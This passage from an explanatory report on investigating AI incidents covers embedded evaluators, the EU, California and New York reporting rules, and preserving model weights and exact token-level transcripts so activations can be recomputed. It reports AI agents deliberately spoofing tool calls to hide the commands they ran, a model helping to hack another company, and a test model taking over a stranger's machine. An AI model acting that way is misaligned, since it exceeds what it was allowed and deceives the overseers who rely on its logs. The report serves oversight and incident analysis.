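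| Goodfire and METR at OpenAI | Separately agreed scopes | Unclear |

Goodfire is an interpretability company, so its assignment is the likeliest of the four at OpenAI to involve activations.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that OpenAI was acting voluntarily.

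These pilots are mostly for assessing risk in advance, and an assessor with a six-week agreement may have left before an incident occurs. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators who are already embedded could investigate an incident immediately, when the model and its logs are most likely to be intact. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

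Outsiders could use interpretability without seeing the model's weights. METR could ask Anthropic to run its natural language autoencoder on transcripts of exercises that really were simulated, which would supply the baseline missing from the readings of Mythos 5. METR would have to trust Anthropic to run the tool properly, but it could reduce the risk by choosing the transcripts itself and including some whose correct answers Anthropic didn't know.

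### What the rules require

Of the main incident-reporting rules, only the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a root cause analysis. The analysis must cover the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must make a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

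California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Like SB 53, it requires a brief description but not a root cause.

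The record-keeping rules also require little. EU signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. California requires developers who publish redacted safety documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years, but these are of little use to someone reconstructing an incident. None of the three sets of incident rules mentions internal analysis or requires a developer to preserve the model that failed.

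The state laws probably wouldn't cover many well-known incidents. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. Grok's antisemitic posts and GPT-4o's flattery don't fit easily into any of these categories.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al., 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and details of the tools the agent used, and that they give investigators this information and access to the system on request. Ezell and colleagues mainly had behavioural causes in mind, but an investigator with a complete log and the right version of the model could also recompute the model's activations.

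### Keeping the model that failed

A developer can recompute activations after an incident from the saved text and weights, so it doesn't have to save the activations at the time. Unlike rerunning the agent, this doesn't require the outside websites or machines the agent was using, because the transcript already contains what they returned.

This makes a big difference to storage. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, each with activations 8,192 numbers long. At two bytes per number, one token takes

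80 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 1.3 million bytes.

Saving every activation for 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take about 1.7 petabytes. The transcripts themselves would take around 5 gigabytes, and the model's weights another 140. Frontier models are larger, but keeping the weights and text would still take much less storage than saving the activations.

The text has to be exact, though, because an activation depends on everything the model has read up to that point, including the system prompt, hidden reasoning, tool results and any summary the software made of earlier events. Even one space can matter. The SolidGoldMagikarp glitch token begins with a space, and if that space is missing from a log, the name splits into several ordinary tokens and the fault disappears. Developers should keep the token IDs that the model received as well as the readable text.

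Gaps in transcripts are harder to repair. Most transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were missing a little activity, partly because agents' containers had reset. Readings taken after a gap could be wrong, unless the model's memory had lost the same text. METR estimates that agents deliberately spoofed tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts, so that the command that ran was different from the one shown. An investigator could still work out what the model was computing as it wrote the false command, but would need other logs to learn what it had done.

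Recomputing activations on a healthy server would also hide some faults. If a broken chip or faulty kernel had corrupted the original activations, as may have happened when ChatGPT produced gibberish in 2024, the recomputed ones would look normal. For those cases, developers need a record of the hardware and serving software. They should also keep any sparse autoencoder or natural language autoencoder trained for the model, since one built for another model generally won't work.

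Keeping all this material conflicts with privacy when the text comes from customers, who may expect a company to delete their conversations. A company could reasonably compromise by preserving only the conversations involved in an incident and restricting who can read them. Test runs, such as those behind the agent intrusions, raise this problem much less often.

Developers can also lose track of versions, because they update models without changing their names. The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew was called GPT-4o, as were the versions before and after it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for as long as the company exists. That should cover Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, but it may not cover the early version of Opus 4.6 that took over a stranger's machine, because a test version may be neither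 released nor heavily used.

OpenAI encrypted the main model from the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that the company still has the weights. Encrypting them was a sensible precaution, since the model had helped to hack another company. But OpenAI could let a small team run the model on an isolated machine without tools or internet access, feed it the saved transcripts and read its activations.
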